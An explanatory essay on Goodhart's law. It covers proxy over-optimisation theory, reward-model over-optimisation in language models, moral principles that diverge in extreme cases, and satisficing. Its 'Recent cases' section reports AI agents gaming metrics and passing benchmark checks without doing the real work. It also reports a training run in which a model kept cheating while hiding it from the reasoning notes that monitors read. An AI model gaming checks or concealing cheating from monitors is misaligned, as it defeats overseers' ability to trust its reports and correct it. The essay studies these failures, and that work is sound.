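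Someone who knew about the fault could throw out every score above 10 and lose almost nothing. The failure therefore requires both a rare, extreme error and an optimiser that does not correct for it.

### Why the tails matter

The *tail* of a distribution is the part far from the average. In a standard normal distribution, values above 3 occur about once in 740 draws and values above 6 about once in a billion. The tails of heavy-tailed distributions thin out much more slowly. Under a power law, for example, errors twice as large might be only eight times rarer.

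*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the effect of selection depends heavily on these tails. It considers an optimiser that keeps only a shrinking top-scoring fraction of options. When the goal and the error are both normally distributed, their correlation with the score weakens among the top scorers, but extremely slowly. When the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error follows a power law, tighter selection at first raises the expected goal, then lowers it sharply, back to the average of 0.5.

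Among the top scorers, the correlation between score and goal can become negative. An option that serves the goal badly needs a larger error to clear a high bar than one that serves it well. If errors follow a power law, options that need larger errors also overshoot the bar by more on average, so the very highest scores tend to belong to the worse options. If errors follow an exponential distribution, the average overshoot is the same for every option, and the score stops being informative.

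Heavy tails can also help. If the goal's tail is heavier than the error's, El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that the correlation between the measure and the goal among the top scorers approaches 1. An investor choosing among start-ups may be in this position, if a few are worth thousands of times more than the rest and the errors in valuing them are modest.

An ordinary check of a proxy may not reveal whether its errors are normal or power-law. Suppose the proxy has a correlation of 0.99 with the goal across all options. With normal errors, the correlation among the options kept remains clearly positive until the optimiser keeps only about one in fifty billion. With power-law errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that keeping fewer than the top 14% could be counterproductive. Selecting the top 1% safely would then require a correlation of about 0.99995.

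*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) sorts the outcomes by where the expected goal ends up as the optimiser selects harder. In the *benign* case, the score loses its correlation with the goal among the top scorers, yet the expected goal still rises to its maximum. In the *weak* case, the expected goal never passes some level below its maximum, however hard the optimiser selects. In the *strong* case, it falls to its minimum. The example with normal errors is benign, and the one with faulty records is weak. El-Mhamdi and Hoang had used "strong" more broadly, for any negative correlation among the top scorers, even if the goal only fell back to its average.

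### When selection does active harm

Falling back to the average is disappointing, but it is catastrophic only if the average option is. If the error is independent of the goal, selecting by score can never do worse on average than choosing at random, however heavy the tails are. If two options have the same error, the one that serves the goal better has the higher score, so it is at least as likely to be selected.

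Active harm needs a further condition, some link that gives bad options larger errors. Majka and El-Mhamdi provide a formula for the normal case. Let *a* be the variance of the goal, *b* the variance of the error and *c* their covariance, which is negative if the error tends to be high when the goal is low. Among options with scores above a high threshold *m*, the expected goal is then approximately:

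*m* × (*a* + *c*) ÷ (*a* + *b* + 2*c*)

The paper studies the case where the goal varies more than the error, in which the fraction is always positive. If the error varies more, the fraction can be negative. For example, with *a* = 1, *b* = 4 and *c* = −1.5, the fraction is −0.25, so the real goal falls by one point for every four points of extra score.

Heavy-tailed errors can make this much worse. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the errors have zero mean and the same variance at every level of the goal, but extreme errors are more common among worse options. As selection tightens, the expected value of the goal falls without limit. Measuring the mean and variance of the errors would not reveal this problem.

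They also simulated a recommendation system with one mistaken assumption, which underestimated how much past recommendations shape what users want. Across 100,000 versions of the system, the score and the real goal correlated at 0.8. The best version achieved 56,539 on the real goal, while the version with the top score achieved 986. El-Mhamdi and Hoang say that such a simple example is not compelling evidence about real systems, but it shows that an ordinary modelling mistake can create a link between error and goal.

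### Competition for resources

A more general source of such a link is that good things compete for the same money, time or attention. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study a designer who cares about several attributes of the world but gives an AI system a score that covers only some of them. Their model makes four main assumptions:

- People are better off with more of any attribute, if the others stay the same.
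- A shared limit restricts how much of everything is possible at once, and each attribute uses up some of it.
- The score rises with every attribute it covers, ignores the others and never changes.
- The system keeps improving the score until it gets as close as possible to the maximum.

If the system settles on a final state, every attribute that the score leaves out will be at its lowest possible level. If one were still above its minimum, the system could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to raise something in the score, so the state would not be final.

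Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a site that recommends content. Their example has four attributes, but two are enough to show the effect. Let *w* be watch time, which the site measures, and *c* be community well-being, which it doesn't. The real value is *w* + *c*. Users have limited attention and the page has limited space, so *w*² + *c*² cannot exceed 100, and neither attribute can be negative. The site starts with a simple chronological feed and then maximises watch time.

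| Watch time (the score) | Community well-being | Real value |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 9.8 | 11.8 |
| 5.0 | 8.7 | 13.7 |
| 7.1 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 9.0 | 4.4 | 13.4 |
| 9.8 | 2.0 | 11.8 |
| 10.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 |

At first the measure works well, because watch time rises a lot for a small loss of well-being. Once watch time passes 7.1, further increases are no longer worth the well-being lost, and by 9.8 the whole gain is gone. The last 2% of watch time eliminates all the remaining well-being. An optimiser too weak to push watch time past 9 would have left everyone better off than the chronological feed did.

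In this example the damage stops at 10, because well-being can't fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove when the loss can grow without limit. An attribute the measure leaves out must be able to fall far enough, and it must be impossible to raise or lower any attribute forever while keeping people's welfare above a given level. The second condition would fail if watch time and well-being were perfect substitutes and used the same resources, because the system could then trade one for the other endlessly without making anyone worse off.

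The model supports the case against crude goals better than it supports value fragility, because in it omitting a value does far more damage than giving it the wrong weight. "Reduce reported crime" leaves out the value of going out at night entirely, much as watch time leaves out well-being. Katja Grace objected that a system trained on many examples is more likely to get every value slightly wrong than to omit one. If the site's score includes well-being at 90% of its proper weight, the result is watch time of 7.4 and well-being of 6.7, which loses about 0.14% of the best possible value. Even at half the proper weight, the loss is only 5%. These losses are small partly because the limit has a rounded shape and the two attributes simply add up, so similar errors about human values may do more damage.

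Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. The designer can use a score that covers the whole state of the world and discourages changes to things nobody mentioned, or can revise the score at intervals as resources shift. For instance, once watch time had reached 7, the site could switch to measuring well-being. They show that in theory regular revision can produce gains even if the system behaves as badly as it can between revisions. If the revisions come soon enough, they restore the kind of feedback that Wiener thought had protected people from their own mistaken purposes.

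### Over-optimisation in language models

Gao and colleagues, then all at OpenAI, measured the effect in language models in 2022. Developers usually train a language model on human preferences by building a *reward model*, which predicts which of two answers a person would prefer, and then adjusting the language model to score well on it. The reward model is a proxy for people's judgement. Paying people to judge enough answers to trace the whole curve would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its judgements and used them as proxies.

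They applied pressure in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, the language model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks one. In reinforcement learning, training repeatedly adjusts the language model towards answers that the proxy scores highly. Under both methods the gold score first rose and later fell while the proxy score kept climbing. Let *d* be a measure of how far the model's answers have moved from where they started. These formulas fitted the gold score well:

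Best-of-*n*: *R* = *d*(α − β*d*)

Reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(α − β log *d*)

Here α reflects the early gains and β reflects how fast they wear off. With best-of-*n*, the gold score peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, it returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times the peak distance. The researchers chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, then tested it successfully up to *n* = 60,000.

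Larger proxy models and more training data generally gave better results. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were barely better than chance. Gao and colleagues attribute the eventual fall mainly to extremal failure, in which training pushes answers outside the range the proxy learned from. Simple regressional noise would have slowed the rise but not reversed it.

A more capable system does not always overoptimise a proxy more than a weaker one. Gao and colleagues trained two language models, one five times the size of the other, against the same reward model. The larger model started with better answers and gained less from training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance from its starting point, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly identical. In this experiment, overoptimisation depended on the amount of optimisation and hardly at all on the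 model's size. But the experiment compared only two sizes, and Gao and colleagues warned that their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, so stronger systems might behave differently.

### Recent cases

By 2026, researchers could watch AI agents optimise measures in practical use instead of stand-ins. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes an agent that ran experiments to improve a system that sorts items into a hierarchy of groups. One of its targets was coherence, or how well the items in a group belong together. The agent found it could raise coherence by making more and smaller groups, until each group at the deepest levels held a single item and the hierarchy was useless.

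The engineers limited the number of levels and added a measure of whether people could use the groups. In 15 runs, with more than 150 rounds of experiments, the agent never met all three criteria for a usable hierarchy at once, and the engineers concluded that the criteria conflicted. Measuring the missing attribute prevented the worst outcome, but someone still had to decide how to trade off the criteria.

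Coding agents have the same incentive when a script checks their work. In one test from *why do models task game*, a study mainly of DeepSeek v4 Pro, the agent has to make a dashboard draw its charts in under 150 milliseconds, as timed by a benchmark script. An agent can pass such a check without making the dashboard faster. The study also found signs that models that game tasks tend to misbehave elsewhere, for instance by answering confidently about a software tool that doesn't exist. It leaves open whether this is due to a general disposition or something else, such as the developer's priorities.

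*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat during complex tasks. So greater capability doesn't inevitably bring more cheating, at least while developers look for it and train against it. This is only as reassuring as their ability to detect cheating is good, because a measure of cheating is itself a proxy.

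Google ran into this problem in a small training run that didn't contribute to any released model. The training put pressure on the model's written reasoning, the notes it makes while working out an answer. Many developers read these notes to check whether a model is cheating.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes this run. During training, words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the model's notes, so anyone who relied on the notes would have thought the model was cheating less. But signs of cheating in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of cheats the model did not mention also rose, from about 11.2% at the start to about 36.4% by the end. If the 26% rise applies to the cheats counted in those percentages, the number of unmentioned cheats roughly quadrupled.

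In a comparable run where the training process could no longer see the notes, talk of cheating stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the pressure on the notes caused the change. In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms the failure looks causal, because training altered the talk of cheating without altering the cheating itself. The model need not have intended to hide anything, since training only had to favour solutions whose notes didn't mention the shortcut.

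The case also bears on correction by other people. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning can check the model only while that reasoning remains informative, and optimisation can make it less informative even when no one is trying to defeat the monitor.

### From theorems to real agents

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, draw a much broader conclusion from the mathematics. They argue that some gap between intention and behaviour is certain, because designers can't state exactly what they want and training never produces a system that exactly satisfies the stated objective. In their view, favourable outcomes require narrow conditions, and nobody can locate in advance the point at which further optimisation becomes harmful. They conclude that strong failure is plausibly the default for general-purpose AI under enough optimisation, and that developers need a principled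 limit on how far they optimise.

There is certainly a gap between the measure and the goal, but the theorems don't show that optimising the measure must do harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's results cover good outcomes as well as bad ones, and which applies depends on tails that nobody has measured for the goals people give to AI systems. Majka and El-Mhamdi list measuring them as future work. The strong case can't be ruled out, which is a reason for caution, especially with a system nobody could correct, but that doesn't make it likely. If the gap is small for every option the system can reach, the earlier bound on small errors implies that even perfect optimisation does little damage.

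Most of the theorems describe a limit, and real systems may stop well short of it. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's examples, with heavy tails on both the goal and the error, harm begins only when the optimiser keeps about the top one option in four million. The turning point has to be found empirically. Gao and colleagues could predict it within their set-up, but only because they had a gold score to compare with the proxy. Developers working with real human values have no such score, though they can increase optimisation in steps and watch for results that start to get worse. They can also limit optimisation deliberately, for instance with a quantiliser, which picks at random from the better options instead of taking the best.

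Even when a proxy fails badly, how much harm it causes depends on factors outside these models. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that a faulty objective does not by itself establish a threat to human existence. The recommendation site in the example could ruin its own community, but its users could leave.

The theorems also concern what a search selects, which may differ from what the selected system wants. When best-of-*n* sampling picks a bad answer because the proxy overrates it, the model that wrote the answer need not have been trying to raise its score. Reinforcement learning might produce a model that pursues the score for its own sake, one that cares about something close to the real goal, or one with a large collection of useful habits. These models would behave differently from one another once they had more power. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*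 (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, proposes a way to measure which training pressures make a given trait more common. Researchers could use such measurements to test arguments about training that have so far been mostly qualitative.

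## Moral principles that agree in ordinary cases and part in extreme ones

A goal can become dangerous when a powerful agent pursues it, even if nothing has been mismeasured. A well-known example from moral philosophy is a principle that its author hoped would keep rulers from doing harm.

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper proposed that governments should aim for "the least amount of avoidable suffering for all" instead of the greatest happiness. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives his reasons. Someone in pain has a claim on our help that someone who is doing well does not. People also agree more easily that poverty, war and disease are bad than on what would make everyone happy. Finally, rulers who promise perfect happiness can excuse any amount of misery on the way to it. Popper wanted small reforms that governments could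 adjust as they went, and his principle suited them because it directed governments to problems everyone could already see.

### The ruler with the painless weapon

In *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958), R. N. Smart replied with the example of a ruler who controls a weapon that can kill the whole human race instantly and painlessly. Everyone now alive would otherwise suffer at least a little before dying naturally, so using the weapon would reduce suffering. If reducing suffering is all that matters, the ruler has a duty to use it. Smart thought using it would plainly be wicked. A classical utilitarian can object that the weapon would also destroy a great deal of happiness, but this objection isn't open to a negative utilitarian, who counts only suffering.

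This ruler has not confused suffering with a proxy for it, because an empty world really does contain no human suffering.

A health minister with the same principle would pay for pain relief, vaccinate children and shorten waiting lists. Killing people would usually be a poor way to reduce suffering, because the survivors would be grieving and afraid. Suppose each of 1,000 people will suffer 10 units over the rest of their life, and each killing causes 30 units of grief and fear among the survivors. If nobody is killed, total suffering is 10,000 units. Killing 990 people raises it to 29,800, but killing all 1,000 at once reduces it to zero. On these invented figures, the principle rules out killing anyone unless everyone is killed at once, which only someone with Smart's weapon can do.

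Smart doubted that negative utilitarianism was safe even for agents with less power. A mourner who accepted it ought to be glad that the dead person would no longer suffer, and a state could license painless killings to prevent social chaos. In *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* (2013), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that the view makes your mother's death about as good as ending all her suffering and letting her live on in constant bliss. He doubts that her family's grief could outweigh so large a benefit.

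Popper also held two other principles, that we should tolerate the tolerant and resist tyranny. A ruler who exterminates everyone seems to violate both. Smart answered that we can justify resisting tyranny by the misery it causes in the long run, and that there is no long run after the weapon goes off. This answer works only if misery is the only objection to tyranny. If people also have a right not to be killed or ruled without their consent, the ruler faces a conflict between principles. Smart thought that anyone who took the first principle seriously would let it override the others, but Popper had not ranked it above them.

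According to Ord, Popper accepted that Smart's conclusion would probably follow if minimising suffering were the criterion of right action, but he had meant it only as one of three rules of thumb for public policy. Restricting it to public policy doesn't help much, since a ruler's decision about such a weapon is public policy. Calling it a rule of thumb helps more, because people can drop a rule of thumb when it gives absurd results. Smart's brother J. J. C. Smart, himself a leading utilitarian, wrote in *Negative utilitarianism* (1989) that it would be uncharitable to read Popper as a negative utilitarian in his brother's sense.

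Even without the weapon, someone who took the principle literally would be drawn towards vast projects. *Karl Popper and Negative Utilitarianism*, a page on a site sympathetic to the view, notes that ending suffering throughout the living world would take a bioengineering project of unparalleled ambition. Popper offered his principle as an alternative to plans on that scale.

### Replacement and the utility monster

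Classical utilitarianism, which counts happiness as well as suffering, has the same problem. Knutsson (2019), in *The World Destruction Argument*, supposes that someone can kill everyone on Earth and replace them with other beings, such as genetically modified animals or conscious machines, whose lives would contain more well-being in total. Classical utilitarianism implies that this would be right, even if the gain were slight and the present world were already a paradise. The philosopher Dale Jamieson described an argument of this kind in 1984, but Knutsson found that academics had barely mentioned it since, though they kept citing the objection to negative utilitarianism.

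The figures below, which are again invented, show how the two theories come apart.

| Future | Happiness | Suffering | Happiness minus suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present people and their descendants live on | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| New beings replace them | 300 | 200 | 100 |
| No one lives | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A classical utilitarian would pick the second future, although it contains five times as much suffering as the first. A negative utilitarian would pick the third, and most people would want the first.

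Knutsson concludes that the world destruction argument gives nobody a reason to prefer classical to negative utilitarianism. He thinks killing to create happiness is worse than killing to prevent suffering, since we already accept some killing of the second kind, such as putting down an injured animal. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because we put the animal down for its own sake, whereas Smart's ruler kills people who have every reason to want to live. But whichever form of utilitarianism fares worse, Knutsson's examples also raise a difficulty for other theories. He describes a mixed theory that values well-being and beauty and also requires people to be courageous. Under this theory, destroying the world and replacing it with a happier and more beautiful one would be justified if someone could do so in a way consistent with a courageous character.

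In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster", a being that gains far more from whatever other people give up than they lose by giving it up. Anyone trying to maximise total well-being would have to sacrifice everyone else to it.

Suppose a planner divides 1,000 units of resources among ten people to maximise total well-being. A person with *x* units has well-being of √*x*, so each extra unit helps less than the one before. The planner therefore gives each person 100 units, which produces a well-being of 10 each. Now a newcomer arrives who gains the same amount of well-being from every unit, however many it already has. If that amount is below about 0.05, the planner gives the newcomer nothing, because anyone who gave up a unit would lose more than the newcomer gained. If the amount is 0.5, the planner gives the newcomer 990 units and leaves each of the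 ten people with one. Total well-being rises from 100 to 505, while the well-being of each of the original ten falls from 10 to 1.

Among ordinary people, maximising total wellbeing leads to much the same choices as a belief in equality, so an egalitarian and a utilitarian could run a food bank together for years without disagreeing. No known person is a utility monster, a being that gains far more wellbeing from resources than anyone else would. But a planner who could design new minds might be able to create one, and the aim of maximising total wellbeing would be a reason to do so.

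### Why rival theories agree in daily life

In *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), J. J. C. Smart defends classical utilitarianism and Bernard Williams attacks it. Smart gives several explanations of why people with different ultimate values can usually work together, each of which depends on some limit to what people can do.

One limit is that people may lack the means to act on a principle. Smart considers whether general happiness would increase if a larger population of contented sheep and pigs replaced most of humanity. He says this could never become a practical issue, because its supporters would not have "the slightest chance" of persuading others to adopt it. That is true, but their lack of influence doesn't settle whether the replacement would be right under the principle. Smart saw that technology could remove such limits. He thought that if people learned to produce a superior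 species or a conscious ultra-intelligent machine, it would matter much more whether someone cared about all sentient beings or only about humans.

Another limit is ignorance of the future. Smart accepts that it would be right to cause misery and death to tens of millions of people if we knew this was the only way to save hundreds of millions from death and greater misery. He thinks such atrocities are wrong in practice because nobody can know this. Neither Jeremy Bentham nor Karl Marx, for example, foresaw the atom bomb. Smart adds that atrocities brutalise the people who carry them out. A planner that could forecast far better than any human, and needed no one to carry out its orders, would have neither reason to hold back. A planner that wrongly believed it could forecast that well would be even more dangerous.

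People also have to worry about losing each other's trust. In H. J. McCloskey's example, a sheriff can prevent riots that would kill hundreds only by framing and executing an innocent man. A utilitarian can usually say that the sheriff should refuse, because the truth might come out and destroy confidence in the law. McCloskey then supposes that the sheriff has excellent evidence that no one will find out. Smart admits, unhappily, that a consistent utilitarian must now favour the execution. Few sheriffs have such evidence, but a ruler who controlled what everyone learned would have it routinely.

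These limits explain why theories make the same recommendations. Scott Alexander (2018), in *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life*, suggests why people don't notice that they hold different theories. He starts with surveys of happiness, in which Scandinavian countries come first if researchers ask people to rate their lives from 0 to 10, Latin American countries if they ask how often people feel positive emotions, and African countries if they ask how meaningful life is. Children learn the word "happy" from easy cases, such as a millionaire with a loving family and a prisoner in chronic pain. Two children may pick up slightly different ideas from these examples and not discover the difference until someone asks them to compare Finland with Costa Rica.

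Alexander thinks people learn morality in the same way. He compares moral theories to the railway lines of the San Francisco Bay Area, which share a route from Balboa Park to West Oakland and then split, one ending in Richmond and another in Warm Springs. Anyone travelling only on the shared stretch doesn't need to know which line they are on. He says that part of what we mean by calling a theory plausible is that it fits the ordinary cases we all agree on. Philosophers would have rejected any theory that approved of stealing from the poor, so agreement between theories in those cases is weak evidence that they agree elsewhere.

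Moral principles diverge more severely at the extremes than height and basketball skill do, since the tallest players are still at least fairly good. If a utilitarian turned all the matter in the universe into nervous tissue feeling euphoria, a religious believer would find the result abominable rather than second-best. Alexander admits that he doesn't know how to describe this mathematically, and his essay argues by analogy without measuring moral disagreement. His own moral sense amounts to following all these principles at once, so once they diverge, every resulting outcome seems repugnant to him.

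### Ordinary rules for fallible agents

Utilitarians have long tried to explain why someone who believes in maximising happiness should still keep promises and refuse to kill. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick distinguished the usefulness of an action from the usefulness of praising it. In *Utilitarianism For and Against*, J. J. C. Smart uses this distinction to defend the common reaction to the sheriff. Even if the execution were right, we should probably fear a man who could go through with it, because he could also do terrible things if he were tempted to act wrongly. A utilitarian might reasonably prefer that both he and the people around him be too squeamish for such acts.

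R. M. Hare turned this idea into a two-level theory. As McDonough (1992) explains in *Moral Rules, Utilitarianism and Schizophrenic Moral Education*, Hare thought people should rely on simple rules in everyday life and calculate the consequences only when the rules conflict or no rule applies. The encyclopedia article *Two-level utilitarianism* adds that Hare thought people should also calculate when "something highly unusual about the case" raises doubts about whether the rules fit it.

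Hare's theory works well for a doctor tempted to kill one patient and give the organs to five others, because she could be wrong about the transplants, she could be caught, and people would stop going to hospital. It works less well for Smart's ruler. A choice about whether humanity should continue is extremely unusual, and people developed the rule against killing in a world where nobody had that choice. So the ruler would have grounds to stop following rules and start calculating just when a mistake would do the most damage.

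Hare could reply that a human ruler calculates badly under such pressure and should stick to the rule. Knutsson doubts this is enough. If killing everyone were the best act, it would probably also be best for at least one person, perhaps a president or dictator, to be prepared to do it when the stakes were high enough. McDonough argues that even in everyday life, rules conflict or give no guidance far more often than Hare supposed. If so, ordinary people would also have to calculate a great deal.

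A more basic difficulty is that Hare's case for everyday rules rests on human error and bias, so it weakens as an agent becomes more capable. His ideal calculator, which he called an "archangel", has superhuman knowledge and none of our weaknesses, and would need no such rules to reason well. It would still have one reason to follow them, but only while it needs people's cooperation, since people can't check its reasoning and may cooperate only if it behaves predictably.

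### Is the principle false, or only limited?

R. N. Smart thought the example of the ruler showed that negative utilitarianism was mistaken. On this view, a criterion of right action has to hold for everyone, including somebody who has acquired a weapon. A health minister who spares her patients only because their relatives would be upset has done the right thing for a bad reason, and her lack of power hides the mistake. Yudkowsky's omnipotence test applies the same reasoning to machines.

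Others hold that a principle can guide people with limited power well but be unfit for anyone without limits. J. J. C. Smart accepted his brother's objection but still recommended, as "a subordinate rule of thumb", that people worry about removing misery before promoting happiness. Bentham and John Stuart Mill might disagree about whether poetry is better than a pub game, but both would rather visit the dentist than have chronic toothache. Ord thinks classical utilitarians can sensibly concentrate on suffering, because they can often do the most good there. A commenter on Alexander's essay compares everyday morality to Euclid's postulate about parallel lines, which worked well for builders of roads and cathedrals but fails in curved space.

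Both views imply that the ruler should leave the weapon alone. On one, the ruler should never have believed the principle; on the other, the ruler has applied a good rule in conditions it was never meant for. The second explanation is incomplete, because a rule of thumb doesn't specify where it stops applying. To recognise that limit, the ruler needs some further value, such as the worth of the lives the weapon would end or people's right to decide their own future. Anyone who defends the principle as a rule of thumb therefore concedes that suffering was never the only thing that mattered. Negative utilitarianism fails here as a complete account of right and wrong unless its supporters accept that the ruler should use the weapon.

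But the same test would condemn most of the principles people live by. Classical utilitarianism fails it because of replacement and the utility monster. A strict rule against injustice also has terrible results in extreme cases, since a sheriff who will never frame an innocent man may have to let hundreds or even millions of people die painfully. So although the ruler is a good test of whether a principle is the whole truth about morality, it doesn't reliably show whether people can live with a neighbour who believes it.

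### Can we trust our reactions to extreme cases?

Some utilitarians reply that our horror at such examples proves little, because we formed our moral feelings in ordinary life. J. J. C. Smart imagines a universe whose only inhabitant takes pleasure in believing that others are in torment. Smart suggests that this disgusts us because real sadists do harm, just as cheese would disgust us if we had received an electric shock whenever we tasted it in childhood. Hare goes further and gives moral intuitions no role at the critical level of moral thinking, as Thomas Nagel explains in the London Review of Books' *Moral Thinking*.

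Large numbers are a particular problem for moral intuitions. Ord notes that we can hardly feel any difference between the suffering of a million people and that of a billion, so he distrusts his own reactions to cases that depend on that difference. This is a good reason to be cautious about intuitions involving galaxies full of blissful robots.

This defence is weaker against Smart's ruler, because we can shrink the case. Suppose fifty people live on a remote island, with lives much like ours and no one elsewhere who will miss them, and a visitor can kill them all in their sleep. Negative utilitarianism still recommends killing them, even though the example involves no vast numbers or unfamiliar pleasures. Knutsson similarly points out, in an appendix he cut from the published paper, that these arguments can be restated with fewer beings and typical human levels of well-being.

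If our reactions to extreme cases are unreliable, though, the principles lose support too, because people came to believe them by checking them against ordinary cases. Someone unsure of both has a strong reason to avoid an irreversible act. Whether a goal is acceptable also doesn't depend only on which moral theory is true. The islanders could reasonably refuse to let the visitor land even if they couldn't refute his philosophy.

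Another commenter on Alexander's essay suggests that no morality works in every possible world, and that anyone who proposes one should describe the conditions in which it works and explain how to maintain them. That is a sensible demand to make of a principle for public policy, and Popper only partly met it when he proposed his.

### Whom to trust with the weapon

If an extreme case refutes a principle outright, we would naturally choose a ruler by examining the candidates' beliefs and appointing one whose principles survive every test. No known principle clearly does, so we would appoint either nobody or somebody whose mistakes we haven't yet found. If a principle's acceptability depends on how much power its holder has, the health minister can keep her principle and her job, but nobody should give her the weapon. Before giving her more power, we would want to know how she behaves when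 her principle recommends something monstrous. A minister who stops and consults other people is safer than one who does what the principle recommends, even if they profess the same beliefs.

Williams, in his half of *Utilitarianism: For and Against*, asks who would make utilitarian decisions. He thinks a utilitarian government would have to manipulate a public that did not share its outlook. For instance, if officials blamed people only when blame was useful, they would have to hide this, because blame works badly on people who think it unfair. Such a government would probably need coercion to survive.

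Williams also expects trouble between powerful rivals. A strict utilitarian must always take the least bad action that will prevent the worst outcome, even if this means striking first. An opponent who knows this will escalate in advance, and the utilitarian must then escalate further. Williams argues that people can avoid this spiral only if they are firmly disposed to do less than the calculation requires. He concludes that general happiness may be greatest when few people, or none, are utilitarians. He leaves open whether this makes the theory unacceptable or means "merely that no one ought to accept it".

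According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Popper wanted to ask how to organise institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers could not do too much damage. He thought it was a mistake to begin by asking who should rule. By that standard, the people in Smart's example had already gone wrong when they let one person control the weapon, whatever principle that person believed in.

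## Aiming for enough instead of the most

A ruler who wanted to reduce suffering to a tolerable level, rather than the lowest possible one, might build hospitals and leave the weapon alone. The danger may therefore depend less on a powerful agent's goal than on how hard the agent pursues it.

### Satisficing and the cost of looking further

In the mid-1950s Herbert Simon, an American economist and political scientist, described a way of choosing that he called *satisficing*. A satisficer decides what would be good enough, examines options one at a time and takes the first that qualifies. Simon meant this mainly to describe how people and animals cope with limited time and knowledge. In one paper he imagines an animal that needs only food, sees a few moves ahead and can store some energy. It can survive by wandering until it sees something to eat, without having to find the richest feeding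 ground.

A superhuman agent may not have those limits. Suppose the flats in a city score anywhere from 0 to 100, with all scores equally likely, and each viewing takes time and trouble equivalent to losing 2 points. If the best flat so far scores *r*, one more viewing improves on it by an average of (100 − *r*)² ÷ 200 points. This exceeds 2 points only while *r* is below 80, so a sensible flat-hunter takes the first flat that scores 80 or more, after about five viewings on average. If the loss per viewing falls to 0.02 points, the standard rises to 98 and the search takes about 50 viewings. At 0.0002 points, the standard is 99.8 and the search takes about 500.

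Simon doubted that people make calculations like this, but he thought their standards rise when good options are easy to find. Moderation that comes from the difficulty of searching will fade as searching gets easier. To keep a superhuman agent moderate, someone would have to make moderation part of its goals or of how it chooses.

### Doing less than one's best

Some philosophers have defended satisficing for agents who could easily do better. In a 1984 symposium on the subject, Michael Slote gave the example of a fairy-tale hero who is granted one wish and asks only that his family be comfortably well off. Slote thought this was rational, although the hero could have had more with no extra effort. He also thought that someone who does enough good does nothing wrong by not doing the most. Philip Pettit replied that it can make sense to stop looking once you have found a good enough option,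 but not to take the worse of two options when you have both in front of you.

Hurka (2014), in *Satisficing and Substantive Values*, distinguishes two meanings of "good enough": above some absolute level of goodness, and reasonably close to the best the agent could bring about. The difference matters more as the agent becomes more powerful. Suppose a city has 10,000 reported crimes a year and the mayor could cut that to 7,000 at most. A mayor who settles for 90% of the possible reduction stops at 7,300. A superhuman planner could cut crime to zero, so 90% of the possible reduction takes it to 1,000, and it may need the curfew and the informers to get there. An absolute target of 8,000 would be the same for both.

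Even the absolute target restricts only the result, so the planner may reach 8,000 by imposing a curfew if that is cheaper than lighting the streets.

Bradley (2006) raises a different problem in *Against Satisficing Consequentialism*. He formulates several versions of the view and argues that each lets people bring about a worse outcome in order to prevent a better one. Suppose fifteen miners are trapped, a rescue team is about to save them all, and a rule permits any act as long as at least ten survive. Under that rule, you may send the team home after it has saved the tenth miner. Some satisficers reply that morality excuses people from doing more only when doing more would require a great sacrifice, but Bradley argues that this doesn't work either. Later defenders have offered versions that they say escape the objection.

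Slote wanted to limit what morality can demand of people, a reasonable aim for people worn out from helping others. But such a limit does little to restrain powerful agents. We mostly want them to refrain from doing harm, and a rule about when they may stop doing good doesn't require that.

### A maximising creed held by moderate people

Effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible, is a test of what happens when ordinary people adopt a maximising goal. Karnofsky, one of the movement's main funders, had long thought its core ideas were beyond dispute. In *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous* (2022), he explains that he changed his mind because maximising anything means putting everything else aside for it, which is a terrible idea unless you are sure you have picked the right thing. Effective altruists can't define or measure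 what they are trying to maximise, and they disagree with each other about it.

He described what the movement would be like if its members acted on the idea without reservation. Some believe that the more people there are in the distant future, the better, and others believe nearly the opposite, so the two groups would have to treat each other as enemies. Many members would make bad friends, and some would conclude that they should lie to donors or break promises whenever that did more good. If even a fifth of members reached this conclusion, everyone else would have less to gain from being honest.

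Karnofsky thought this had mostly not happened in practice, and he credited the members rather than the ideas. Most were "reasonable, non-fanatical human beings" with mixed values, who took useful jobs, gave away an unusual amount of money and otherwise lived much as they would have anyway. A commenter thought the pressure towards moderation was stronger than Karnofsky allowed, since people want to be liked, have a normal life and avoid embarrassing one another.

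One could object that a competent maximiser would avoid the bad behaviour because it would do less good. Karnofsky answered that spreading a sound goal can still do harm, because many of the people who adopt it will pursue it badly. He also thinks honesty is good in itself, and would be uneasy about any argument against it, however strong it seemed.

Two months later the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of the movement's biggest donors, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. Karnofsky said afterwards that he would leave most of the essay as it was but make the part about avoiding these dangers less reassuring. The case shows how much damage one person with enough money can do, even if nearly everyone else in a movement is moderate, though a single case can't show that the creed caused the fraud.

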